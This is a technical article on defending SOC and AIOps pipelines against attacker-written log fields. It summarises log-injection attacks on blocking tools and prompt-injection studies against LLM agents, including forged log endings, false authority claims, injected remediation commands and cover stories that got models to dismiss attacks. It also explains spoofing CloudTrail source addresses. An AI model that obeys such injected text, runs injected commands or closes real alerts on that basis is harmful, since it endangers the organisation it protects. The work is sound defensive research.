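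WHOIS is a service for finding out who registered a domain or an address block. Whoever registers a domain supplies the organisation's name, and can often enter one that isn't theirs. The creation date is more reliable because the registry sets it. An attacker can still get an old date by buying an old domain, so a recent date is better evidence of danger than an old one is of safety. For an address block, the record usually identifies the hosting company, which may be accurate but doesn't identify the customer who rented the machine.

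Geolocation databases estimate where an IP address is. An outsider normally can't write to the vendor's database, but he can choose which country it returns by renting a machine there. Choosing among about 250 countries gives him at most 8 bits of control over the field. Some vendors also use location lists that network operators publish for their own addresses, so an attacker who runs a network might be able to claim a false location without moving any machines.

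A lookup in the company's own records can also mislead. Suppose the SIEM looks up 10.20.0.15 in the equipment inventory, finds the payroll server, and adds that server's owner and department to the invented login. The company wrote both values and both are correct, but they describe a machine that had nothing to do with the login. Under the lookup rule, a field's grade therefore also depends on who can affect which record is chosen.

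### Raw messages and model summaries

The raw message is easy to forget, but it takes the tier of its least trusted part. If a team removes the user agent field from a model's prompt but leaves the raw message in, the prompt still contains the user agent.

Extracting a value from the raw message can restore its original tier if the client can't forge the boundaries between parts of the message. The timestamp in the SocialNet entry comes before any text from the client, so a parser can find it reliably. Values that come after the client's text are safe only if the log escapes that text properly. Tenable's researchers exploited such a boundary by putting text in the User-Agent header that seemed to end the field early.

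Grading a language model's summary is harder because nobody can state exactly how the output depends on the input. The safest assumption is that the model copies text from its prompt, so the summary should get the tier of the least trusted text there. In one SocialNet experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker's log text gave a false explanation for a fault and recommended installing software from a source the attacker had chosen. The agent's report repeated both. It also gave the web server's exact version, which the agent had looked up itself. A reviewer who checked the version would have found it correct and might then have trusted the recommendation.

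The summary keeps its tier when software stores it. If the SIEM saves it in a field called "analysis" and another model reads that field a week later, that model may be reading the attacker's text under a name that suggests the company's own conclusions. The same can happen immediately in some AIOps systems, where one agent's findings go directly to another agent that carries out the repair.

A team can reduce the text capacity by restricting the output. A model that can answer only "malicious", "harmless" or "unclear" produces a field that holds at most 1.6 bits, too few to pass on an instruction, although an attacker may still influence the verdict. A free-text summary could also move to a higher tier if the model had seen only system-generated values, but the team would have to know everything the model read, including any records an agent fetched while working.

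## Which fields may group events, trigger rules and name response targets

A tier table affects decisions only when software consults it. Security software uses field values to decide which events belong together, whether to raise or suppress an alert, which processing step comes next, and which address or account to act on. An attacker who controls a value can steer the decision that depends on it. Long before language models were used to read logs, some blocking tools let attackers choose whom to block.

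### Daniel Cid's attacks on blocking tools

DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban are open-source tools that look for repeated login failures in a server's logs and block the address responsible. In *Log injection*, Cid (2007) showed that an outsider could make all three block an address of their choice. He attacked DenyHosts 2.6, BlockHosts 2.0.3 and Fail2ban 0.8, the latest versions when he announced the flaws on 6 June 2007.

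A client that connects to an SSH server first sends a line identifying its protocol version. If the line is invalid, the server logs an error that quotes the line and ends with the client's real address. Cid sent a line that imitated the log message for a refused user and included a false address. DenyHosts searched for that message with a pattern that could match anywhere in a log entry, so it matched the quoted imitation and extracted the false address. After five repetitions, the default threshold, DenyHosts added the false address to the server's list of refused hosts.

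The pattern also accepted any text in place of an address, and the list of refused hosts accepts the word "all". Cid used this to make a server refuse SSH connections from everyone. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-4323* (2007), an official record of the DenyHosts flaw, rates it medium severity.

The Fail2ban attack used the same SSH log message. BlockHosts was also vulnerable through an FTP server's log, where an attacker could enter a username containing text that looked like the end of the username field and the start of the next.

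In each case the log entry also contained the true address. To fix DenyHosts, Cid ended the pattern with a dollar sign, as the SocialNet pattern does. The imitation then fails to match because the real address comes after it. The Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers released patches, but DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published.

Tavis Ormandy (2007) objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that he had reported similar attacks the year before, and called the tools "fundamentally flawed". He recommended enforcing strong passwords and ignoring attempts to guess them. He said anyone who insisted on blocking should read btmp, a file that stores failed logins as fixed-format records. Cid (2007) answered that the earlier patches for DenyHosts and Fail2ban covered only addresses hidden in usernames, and that a central server can't read btmp the way it can read syslog. But he agreed that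 every automated response carries serious risk.

Later reports largely supported Ormandy's pessimism. GCVE's *CVE-2013-2178* (2013) describes four Fail2ban filters for Apache logs that let remote attackers block arbitrary addresses, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2013-7176* (2014) describes a mail filter that attackers could exploit in the same way with a crafted email address. Fail2Ban's *Developing Filters* now explains how to add log-injection lines as test cases that must not match. A newer replacement, fail2ban-rs, includes a test that an address inside a username doesn't displace the real one.

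### A correlation key without client text

A correlation key is the set of fields that software compares to decide whether events belong to the same session or incident. Manivannan and Alharthi designed one for a decoy AWS storage bucket, which no legitimate user has a reason to open. When someone opens it, a language-model agent investigates. One action can produce eight or more CloudTrail records, so the agent receives whole sessions instead of single events.

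Their design reduces each event to nine fields:

| Field | Meaning | Class | In the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When the event happened | Provider-derived | No, but it limits the gap between events |
| Source address | Where the request came from | Provider-derived | Yes |
| Access key | The credential behind the request | Provider-derived | Yes |
| Principal | The user or role session that acted | Provider-derived | Yes |
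| Bucket | The storage container | Provider-derived | Yes |
| Event name | The operation, such as a download | Provider-derived | No |
| Error code | Why AWS refused the request, if it did | Provider-derived | No |
| Object key | The name of the stored file | Client-supplied | No |
| User agent | The client's description of itself | Client-supplied | No |

Two consecutive events belong to the same session if all four key fields match and no more than 15 minutes separate them.

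Adding the user agent to the key would let an attacker split his activity into separate sessions, because he can change his user agent freely. Suppose a rule fires when one session contains ten downloads, and the attacker wants 100 files. If he changes his user agent after every nine downloads, the system records 12 sessions, none of which reaches the threshold.

The four-field key makes splitting harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can connect from another machine or obtain new temporary credentials, which change both the access key and the recorded principal. For a role session, the principal can also include the session name, which the caller usually chooses, so the key may contain a little client-controlled text. A team can remove the session name and keep the role's own identifier.

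An attacker can also split one attack into separate incidents by waiting. In one of Manivannan and Alharthi's ten test scenarios, a script listed the bucket's contents, paused for 20 minutes, and then downloaded a file. The agent reported two unrelated incidents. If the limit were longer, an attacker could simply pause for longer. The reported time from first event to finished report was four to five minutes, including three spent waiting for the session to close, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-minute limit. A team that copies the design should measure this delay itself.

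Manivannan and Alharthi propose a second stage that would rejoin such sessions, though they haven't built it. It would look back over a longer period H for sessions with the same principal or access key, and give each a score:

$$s = w_1\,\text{overlap} + w_2\,e^{-g/H} + w_3\,\text{sequence} + w_4\,\text{resources}$$

Here g is the gap between the sessions. "Overlap" counts matching key fields, and a matching principal counts for more than a matching address because many people can share an address. "Sequence" is higher when the combined events look like one attack progressing, and "resources" is higher when both sessions touched the same files. The software would merge sessions whose score exceeds a threshold, but the paper doesn't give values for the weights, the period or the threshold.

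The file comparison would use hashes of the object keys, which keeps the attacker's text out of the scoring. The attacker can still lower the score by touching different files each time.

The prototype keeps client-supplied fields out of the correlation key, but that is the only protection against injected text that it implements. The paper specifies four more:

1. Shorten and escape client-supplied fields when they arrive, and neutralise control characters and text that imitates the prompt's own delimiters.
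2. Let correlation and scoring software read these fields only as salted hashes, which are hashes computed with an added random value.
3. Put the fields in a marked region of the prompt, and tell the model that the region contains data.
4. Escape the fields again in the finished report, so that a crafted filename can't change the document's structure.

Manivannan and Alharthi's agent fully reconstructed nine of the ten scenarios, but they ran no injection test, and none of the scenarios included an instruction in a filename or user agent. They propose a test that would check whether the model acts on such text, whether it makes an unintended tool call, and whether the text still appears in the report. They argue that the text should appear, because hiding evidence is also a failure.

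Some client-supplied fields are suitable for correlation keys. Suppose 100 rented machines each try one password on Okafor's account. Grouping by source address gives 100 groups with one failure each, whereas grouping by attempted username gives a single group of 100. The attacker supplies the username but can't change it without giving up on that account. (He may be able to change its capitalisation, so the software should ignore case.) Similarly, the attacker chooses the bucket in Manivannan and Alharthi's key but can't get the same files by naming a different one. Before adding a field to a key, a team should ask what the attacker would lose by changing its value.

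### Matching, believing and obeying

Reading client-supplied fields only as hashes may work for correlation, but it would severely weaken detection. A salted hash can show whether two URIs are identical, but not whether one contains database commands. Attacker-written fields often hold the strongest sign of an attack, because the attack has to pass through them. Barnes (2026) makes the same point in *OpenSec* about analysts, who have to read phishing emails and malicious logs to do their job.

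Fixed rules therefore have to read attacker-written fields. That is compatible with distrusting them, because software can do three different things with a value:

- **Match it.** A rule checks whether a URI contains database commands. The alert needs only one fact to be true, that a client sent this text, and the log entry is good evidence of that.
- **Believe it.** A parser takes 10.20.0.15 from the X-Forwarded-For header and records it as the source of the login. This requires the client to have told the truth.
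- **Obey it.** A model finds an instruction in the user agent and follows it.

A rule can safely match text in a field from any tier, provided that it outputs a fixed label and not a piece of the matched text. DenyHosts made the mistake of matching a message and then using the address inside it as if it were reliable. Obeying instructions found in a field is never acceptable. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that the most important defences separate a field's provenance from the instruction channel before a model reads anything.

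An attacker can deliberately trigger a match to raise a false alarm, and can often avoid one by rewording their text, so the absence of a match is very weak evidence that there was no attack.

### Suppressing alerts and choosing the next step

An attacker-written field may increase the scrutiny an event gets but should never reduce it. A suspicious user agent can raise an alert, but one that names the company's own vulnerability scanner shouldn't suppress an alert, because any client can send that name. The same applies to derived fields. If the SIEM lowers an alert's priority because X-Forwarded-For holds an internal address, outsiders can lower the priority of alerts they trigger.

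Even a system-generated field can be a poor reason to suppress an alert. For example, if a team ignores unusual logins during Sunday maintenance, an attacker can avoid an alert by logging in then, even without being able to change the timestamp.

The choice of the next processing step needs the same care, as an experiment with cheap filters illustrates. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put a checking system between a SIEM and the model that analyses its alerts. The checks caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, but each harmless input needed three model calls. To save time, they tried two filters in front of the checks:

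| Filter in front of the full checks | Hostile inputs caught | Model calls per input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 3.00 |
| Fixed patterns that can block an input but never clear it | 95.0% | 2.88 |
| Small model that can clear an input | 58.0% | 1.15 |

The small model cleared many hostile inputs, which then skipped the full checks. The fixed patterns couldn't cause this failure, because an input that matched none of them still went through every check. On their own, the patterns caught all 50 inputs disguised with tricks such as lookalike letters or base64, but Koutidis and colleagues had built them to undo those same disguises. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well they would catch new ones.

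Attackers can also use blocking to suppress evidence. When this system's input check blocks an input, the analysing model never receives it, and the caller gets a stock refusal. If the SOC did not follow up on refusals, an attacker could keep his own log entry out of the analysis by adding an obvious injection to it. A person should therefore review blocked records.

### Naming the target of a response

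In the paper's live test, Koutidis and colleagues limited the model to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, killing a process or disabling a user. The model supplied the target, and software checked that the target was in the right format. The model proposed 41 actions from 54 simulated alerts, and the system carried out none of them without approval.

All 36 responses to a password-guessing attack named the right address. When the scenario required killing a process, the model took the target from the wrong field, and the form check would have rejected it. When an attacker was misusing a valid account, the model never proposed disabling the account. Four times, it proposed blocking the address in the log instead, which Koutidis and colleagues describe as a drift towards the most prominent field.

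The form check would have stopped Cid's "all", because that isn't an address, but not his false addresses.

Xuan Dong Nguyen proposes a stricter rule: every argument of a privileged action must come from a trusted parsed field, never from a model's free text. Without this defence, attackers hijacked a deployed system's responses in three of eight scenarios, and in one of them the system blocked its own network gateway. With the full defence, they hijacked none. The test covered only eight scenarios and one model. The rule also relies on the parser, and the false address in Cid's attack came from a parsed field too.

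Labelling the evidence for the model probably isn't enough. Barnes gave four models a simulated intrusion to contain, with a trust label on each piece of evidence. Depending on the model, only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions came after it had fetched trusted evidence about the target, and 45% to 82.5% of episodes included at least one wrong containment. When the injected text was framed to suit its security context, models ran a tool with a value found only in that text, such as a domain or host name, in 15% to 25% of episodes. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer ones may do better, but a team shouldn't rely on a model to follow the labels.

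Software outside the model can enforce limits on how fields are used. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a system that requires a model to output its proposed action, target and evidence in a fixed format. It then rejects high-impact actions if the evidence comes from a source with a low trust score. In ten cases with injected instructions, the attack succeeded eight times without this check and never with it. The cases were synthetic, and the model was GPT-4, which is now old.

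In Addington's sample policy for Agent-Lock, the software looks up the trust score of the first source the model cites, so a hijacked model could cite a source with a higher score. Teams that copy Agent-Lock should first change the software to fetch the cited record and check the source in that record.

The trust scores also change with experience:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\tau_{\text{old}} + \eta\,y$$

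Here τ is the score of a field from a particular source, η is the learning rate, and y is 1 if the evidence turned out to be good and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user agent's score starts at 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 and η is 0.1. After 14 good outcomes in a row, the score passes the threshold, although any client can still write anything in the field. Experience should be able to lower a field's score, but the field's tier should set a maximum.

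Comparing text does not always show where a target came from. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that traces the material in an agent's actions, reports difficulty when parameters have been rewritten or legitimate content reused. For example, the address 10.20.0.15 could appear in X-Forwarded-For and, legitimately, in another event's source address field. A simpler method is to have the model return an event ID and a field name, such as the source address of evt-58213, and let software read the value.

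The model could still pick the wrong event, so some targets need protection regardless of the evidence. Agent-Lock never lets the agent isolate or shut down the company's most critical machines, and it treats any machine missing from the inventory as one of them. This rule depends on the inventory, which an outsider normally can't edit, rather than on the log.

Account lockouts are an exception. Many systems lock an account after several failed logins, so they act on an attacker-written username, and anyone who knows Okafor's username can lock Okafor out. A lockout of a few minutes may be worth that risk because it slows password guessing and ends by itself, but disabling the account until an administrator intervenes usually isn't.

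### Routing the login record

The table applies when the attacker is an outsider without an account, there is no proxy, and the parser keeps X-Forwarded-For separate from the source address. It allows blocking the source address because the server observed it, although the address may not be reliable enough to justify that.

| Field | Group events? | Raise an alert or require a stricter check? | Suppress an alert or allow a lighter check? | Name a response target? |
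|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event ID | No, each event has its own | No | Only to discard duplicate copies | No, but it can identify the record that holds the target |
| Sensor timestamp | Yes, to measure gaps | Yes | No, the attacker chooses when to act | No |
| Source address | Yes | Yes | Only for the company's own scanners | Yes, for a limited time and never a protected address |
| X-Forwarded-For | No | Yes | No | No |
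| URI | No | Yes | No | No |
| User agent | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attempted username | Only to count attempts on one account | Yes | No | Only for a short lockout |
| Status code | No | Yes | It may lower a login alert's priority, because the server did refuse the login | No |
| Reverse DNS name | No | Yes | No | No |

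## How each field is encoded and how much of it a model sees

Fixed rules can safely match an attacker's text because they do nothing else with it. A language model may treat false claims in the text as true or follow instructions in it, so a team that uses one has to decide how much of each field to put in the prompt, from the whole text to none of it.

The table shows three fields of the invented login under each option. To show how the options differ, the example has the client add "authorised test" to the front of its user agent, as a harmless stand-in for an injected instruction or a false claim.

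| Option | URI | User agent | Attempted username |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | `/login?next=/payroll` | `authorised test Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)` | `m.okafor` |
| Escaped and delimited text | `<uri>/login?next=/payroll</uri>` | `<agent>authorised test Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)</agent>` | `<user>m.okafor</user>` |
| Text limited to 20 characters | `/login?next=/payroll` | `authorised test Mozi` | `m.okafor` |
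| Encoded text (base64) | `L2xvZ2luP25leHQ9L3BheXJvbGw=` | `YXV0aG9yaXNlZCB0ZXN0`, and so on | `bS5va2Fmb3I=` |
| Extracted features | Existing page, redirects inside the site | Claims Windows, no known browser, 57 characters | Matches an existing account |
| Consistent placeholder | `URI-7` | `USERAGENT-42` | `USER-12` |
| Nothing | | | |

X-Forwarded-For and the reverse DNS name would get the same treatment. The event ID, timestamp, status code and validated source address stay unchanged in every row, since hiding them would lose evidence without keeping out any instructions. The order is rough because, for example, encoded text exposes as much as raw text to a model that can decode it.

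Leaving a field out blocks everything the attacker wrote there, but the model then can't tell whether a user agent was removed or the request never had one. A missing user agent can be a sign of a crude script, so it is usually better to replace the value with a placeholder than to omit the field.

### Tags, filters and fixed answers

Raw text keeps all the evidence but blocks no attacks. Delimiting puts a tag before and after each value, and escaping replaces characters that could imitate a tag, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`. Both keep all the evidence, and together they stop a value from closing its own field early, the technique Tenable's researchers used to get their text out of the user agent. This protection is reliable for software that parses the tags, but a language model processes the tags as more text, so only testing can show how much they help.

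Pandey and Bhujang ran such a test with one model, gpt-4o-mini. It had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The malicious entries contained one of four kinds of injected text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, in which a supposed SOC administrator vouches for the entry
- forged structure, such as a fake end-of-log marker followed by a harmless verdict
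- an order made to look like encoded data

Three tasks, four kinds of text and four defences gave 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones. An attack succeeded if the model classified a malicious entry as benign, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or recommended doing nothing.

The weakest defence was a plain prompt. The second put tags around each field and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The other two also used tags, but one added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases, and the other made the model choose from a few labels or prewritten sentences.

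| Defence | Mean success over all attacks and tasks | False authority, classification | Forged structure, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and restricted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The means make the attacks look weaker than they were because two of the four rarely worked. The orders disguised as encoded data failed in every condition, and the direct orders never succeeded more than 15% of the time. A real attacker would presumably avoid both. For the other two attacks alone, the means are 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5%, so restricted answers no longer do slightly better than the keyword filter.

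False claims of authority succeeded more often with tags and restricted answers (33%) than with tags alone (15%). The gap is about twice the margin of error that Pandey and Bhujang give for a single rate, so it's probably not chance. They explain that the restriction acts after the model has read the claim. That would explain why the restriction didn't help, but not why it made things worse. They also suggest that a forced choice tips doubtful cases towards "benign". This is plausible, though the paper lists three permitted labels in one place and calls the choice binary in another.

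When forged structure fooled the model under the plain prompt, the summary left out the attack or played it down, but never called the entry benign. A monitor that searches summaries for a false verdict would therefore miss these cases.

Better escaping might not have helped much. In the paper's examples, the fake end-of-log markers don't match the field tags in the defended prompt, so any parser would have ignored them. Yet the model followed forged structure in 75% of the tagged summaries. Escaping still belongs in the pipeline because parsers and dashboards depend on exact syntax.

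Pandey and Bhujang's results tables don't include the error rate on the harmless entries, so it's unclear how much the filter and the restricted answers reduce accuracy.

### How much depends on the model

The rates for gpt-4o-mini are a poor guide to those of other models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models in April 2026 on a riskier job, in which an agent reads cloud logs and can run commands. Each of the 32 attack texts contained a harmful command, and many imitated ordinary log content, such as a fix taken from a company procedure. Shah's software intercepted the commands instead of running them. The table shows how often the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the injected one.

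| Model | Told it can fix problems | Told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The differences are large, even between two models from the same company. The measure counts only injected commands, which makes Sonnet look safer than it was. Sonnet never ran an injected command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so part of its 86.2% may reflect a tendency to run whatever it reads.

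The low numbers in the last column show that forbidding an action usually works. The column doesn't measure whether the models still treated the injected text as true and repeated it in their reports, which is the main danger for a SOC that uses a model only to write summaries.

Shah also tested commercial filters for detecting prompt injection. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 texts and Google's flagged none, but they recognised the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log formatting. So a team with a filter should probably give it each attacker-written value separately instead of whole log entries. Removing only the suspicious part isn't enough. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a harmful web address in an injected command, deleted it, and ran the rest.

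In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an average attack success rate of 83.4% across three production models, much higher than Pandey and Bhujang found. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Combining input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The two studies' baselines differ too much for either to predict the rate in a particular SOC, but both found that some attacks still succeed against layered defences.

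Newer models resist injection better, at least in general tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own comparison, which wasn't about logs. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and external content, which is how logs normally reach an agent.

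*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested log fields with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, on simulated attacks against a large company. The models had to decide whether an alert needed an analyst, and the prompt told them to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed instructions in attacker-written fields made flash-lite close only one case and Gemini 4 none.

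Canale then had another model act as the attacker, writing text for the fields that an attacker controls, such as a command line or a user agent, and trying again after seeing each verdict. Flash-lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text, and the attacker got 56% of the rest dismissed within eight tries. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 without added text and 17% of the rest after one try, and the next three tries got no more dismissed. The successful texts were cover stories rather than instructions, such as a claim that the reliability team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent fix.

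These rates may be too high, because an attacker outside a simulation would rarely learn the verdict. But a cover story is a plausible false statement, and a model can believe it even while treating it strictly as data. Tags and warnings are meant to keep a model from obeying instructions in the data. As models get better at ignoring those instructions, false statements may become the larger part of the problem.

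### Shorter and encoded text

A length limit is worth having because attackers can otherwise write a lot of text into a field. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, reports that two request headers let outsiders write nearly 15 KB into the logs of OpenClaw, an AI assistant. That is enough plain text for several pages of instructions.

However, a limit that leaves useful evidence also leaves room for an attack. One of Pandey and Bhujang's examples of forged structure is 20 characters long, so it would fit the limit in the first table. An attacker can also spread text over several fields, as Neaves did, or over several entries.

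A length limit also gives the attacker some control over what gets cut. He can start a URI with 200 harmless characters so that his database commands fall beyond the limit. Detection rules should therefore read the full value before anything shortens it, and the shortened version should include the original's length.

A more basic weakness of encoding is that a model that can decode a URI well enough to find database commands in it can also decode an instruction, while a model that can't decode it misses both. Pandey and Bhujang's disguised instructions don't test this, because they were in plain English with a label that made them look like base64.

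URL encoding is weaker still, since it replaces spaces and most punctuation but leaves letters readable, as in `authorised%20test`. Pasquini and colleagues provide some evidence about it from their attacks on AIOps agents. They injected text that gave a plausible cause for a fault and recommended one of three harmful repairs. The agents adopted the recommended repair in 90% of 180 trials, which comprised five runs of each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and the three repairs.

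The success rate was 97% on SocialNet and 92% on AstronomyShop, but 82% on HotelReservation, where the text could get in only through URLs recorded in traces. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to URL encoding, but the applications also differ in other respects, so encoding may not explain all of the drop. A rate of 82% in 60 trials means 11 failures, but their chart of failed attacks shows 13 for HotelReservation, which would lower its rate to 78% and the overall rate to 89%. Either way, the encoded text still worked in about four out of five trials.

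### Placeholders in place of text

Replacing a value with a placeholder keeps its text out of the prompt entirely. Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, sits between the telemetry and the agent. When an entry matches a template from the setup phase, the software replaces each untrusted value with a label and a number, then reassembles the entry. In their example, a failed login entry has a false explanation where the username should be, and the agent receives `User#12` instead of that explanation. The same value gets the same placeholder across runs.

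With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. Existing detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of the same texts, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. Like Canale's cover stories, these texts didn't look like prompt injections. When Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injections on the easiest target, none worked, and the agent usually recognised them as hostile.

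The result is strong evidence that the mechanism works, since a model can't follow text it never receives, but weaker evidence that the setup phase finds every field. AIOpsShield finds the fields with the same crawler and fuzzer that delivered the attacks, so this test couldn't expose a field those tools miss.

Consistent numbering preserves some useful evidence, such as 100 failures against one username. It doesn't show that the account belongs to the finance director, or that two user agents differ by a single character. An attacker who copies the user agent of the company's own scanner will also get the scanner's placeholder, and a model that has seen earlier reports may treat the attacker's requests as routine.

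Pasquini and colleagues checked whether placeholders make an agent worse at its normal work. They ran a GPT-4.1 agent three times on each of 12 tasks, without any attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

That result is reassuring, but it covers a narrow set of tasks. Five of the 12 tasks failed every time under both conditions, so they couldn't have shown a drop in performance. On the other seven, the agent succeeded in 18 of 21 runs under one condition and 17 of 21 under the other. Judging by the task names, all 12 involved either a wrong port setting or an unregistered database user. An agent can diagnose either fault without knowing what any visitor typed.

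### When the hidden text is the evidence

AIOpsShield is based on the assumption that text from users adds little to diagnosing a fault. But in an intrusion, that text may be what an investigator needs most. Pasquini and colleagues tested only IT operations, so their experiments don't show whether the defence suits security work.

In one of Pandey and Bhujang's successful attacks, a URI contained both an attempt to inject database commands and a forged end to the log, and the model described the entry as routine traffic. Replacing the URI with a placeholder would have removed the forged ending, but also the clearest sign of the attack.

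How much a placeholder hurts detection depends on the attack. Pandey and Bhujang's malicious entries covered six kinds of attack, and the last column below gives a judgement about each one, not a measurement.

| Attack | Main evidence | With placeholders alone |
|---|---|---|
| Database commands in a request | The text of the request | Lost |
| Path traversal, which asks for files outside the website's folders | The text of the URI | Lost |
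| Operating-system commands in a request | The text of the request | Lost |
| Credential stuffing, which tries stolen usernames and passwords | Many usernames with failed logins | Kept |
| DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data out in DNS queries | Many long, random-looking names | Partly kept, as a count of different names |
| Scanning | Many requests, often for missing pages | Kept |

Placeholders alone therefore work for attacks that show up in counts, but they hide the main evidence of the first three attacks in the table. They would hide even more of the evidence in email, because a phishing message consists almost entirely of text the attacker wrote.

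A team can recover part of the loss by computing facts about a value before hiding it. Fixed rules read the raw text, as they do for detection, and the model receives their results next to the placeholder. The login record could then look like this:

```
event ID: evt-58213
time: 2026-10-05 09:14:22 UTC
source address: 203.0.113.45
status: 401
URI: URI-7 (existing page, redirects inside the site, no attack pattern)
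user agent: USERAGENT-42 (claims Windows, no known browser, 57 characters)
username: USER-12 (matches an existing account)
X-Forwarded-For: ADDRESS-3 (private address, sent by the client)
reverse DNS: NAME-5 (does not resolve to the source address)
```

A program can choose each field's encoding from the tier table and the text capacity marks. The model receives system-generated fields unchanged, along with validated fields that have almost no room for text. For any field with room for a sentence, even one in the middle tier, it receives a placeholder and features instead.

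The features leave an attacker little control. Suppose the rules assign each user agent one of 8 operating systems, one of 32 browsers, and one of about 1,000 lengths. The attacker then controls at most 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 bits through the user agent, which is less than three characters of text, compared with about 6,600 bits before.

This version also reduces the risk of misinforming the model. The model can report that somebody at 203.0.113.45 failed to log in to an existing account and sent a private address in a header, without naming M. Okafor or the internal address. Software can restore the real values when it displays the report to an analyst, but it should store the version with placeholders in case another model reads the report later.

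Features still cover only what somebody thought to compute, and Canale's results suggest that this matters a great deal. His tuned detection rules found 85% of the simulated attacks of the types they were tuned on, but only 22% of those from ten types he wrote afterwards. Although these rules were meant to raise alerts, not to provide descriptions for a prompt, any list made in advance has the same weakness. A feature such as "unlike any earlier request to this page" would help a little, because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular attack.

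The raw text should also stay available to people. AIOpsShield doesn't alter the stored log, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (D. Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping the full text that reviewers need in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Even so, the stored text may go unread. If a model dismisses an alert after reading only `URI-7`, the analyst never opens the record that contains the database commands.

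For that reason, a model shouldn't be able to close an alert when it can't read the main evidence. Canale's complete pipeline limits the model's authority in a similar way. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a high risk score go to analysts whatever the model's verdict. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 attacks that the pipeline detected reached analysts this way, and Gemini 4 hid none of the remaining 25. In three further periods it hid four attacks, so the limit reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. The simulated company suffered far more attacks than a real one would, so these figures are a poor guide to how much work the design would create for analysts.

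The model could also be allowed to request missing information. Returning the raw text would bring back the original risk, because an attacker can design a record so that the model requests its text. It is safer to have a separate component read the text and answer the model's queries about it.

Code can answer some of these questions. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, in which a model writes code that runs over the logs in a sandbox with no outbound network access. A model could search 10,000 URIs for database commands this way without reading most of them. Sieve still puts some sample lines in the prompt so the model can work out the format. For partly untrusted sources, the paper suggests first stripping suspected attacker-controlled content from the samples, and having a person review the code before it runs on critical logs. If the results go back to the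 model, software should limit them to counts and event IDs.

Other questions can only be answered by reading the text, such as whether an email is trying to get somebody to pay a false invoice. A second model, without tools or access to other data, could read the email and pick its answer from a fixed list. The main model would receive only that answer and a reference to the email. Shah and Kathrotia describe similar systems, in which variables stand in for untrusted outputs. The fixed list stops the second model from passing on an instruction, but a false claim of authority can still influence its answer, as it did in Pandey and Bhujang's test. The answer can therefore justify raising an alert, but not closing one.

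## Where the classification goes wrong

Manivannan and Alharthi put the source address in their correlation key because AWS supplies it. The CloudTrail table given earlier placed sourceIPAddress in the middle tier on a similar assumption, that an attacker can change the recorded address only by connecting from another machine. In at least one situation, he can choose almost any address.

### Source addresses that the caller picks

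*Detecting Obfuscated Attacker IPs in AWS*, written by Khanashvili for the security company Hunters in May 2021, describes how an attacker can choose the IP address that CloudTrail records. AWS customers can assign any addresses they want to the machines in their private networks, called VPCs, even addresses that belong to someone else on the internet. A VPC endpoint connects such a network directly to AWS services, and when a request passes through the endpoint, CloudTrail records the machine's address inside the network. An attacker with stolen credentials can therefore send requests through an endpoint in his own AWS account, and the victim's log will show the address he gave his machine.

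At the time, 125 AWS services supported endpoints. The Hunters team tested 44 of them and got its chosen address into the log. Khanashvili suggests that an attacker might want an address such as the victim's VPN address, an administrator's home address, or a security vendor's address that the victim has exempted from its alerts.

The correlation key is affected first, because an attacker no longer needs a second machine with a different internet address to split a session. Human investigators rely on the field too. In a worked example on its security blog, AWS uses a recurring source address to help link separate events to a single attack. An automated response could also block the company's own VPN.

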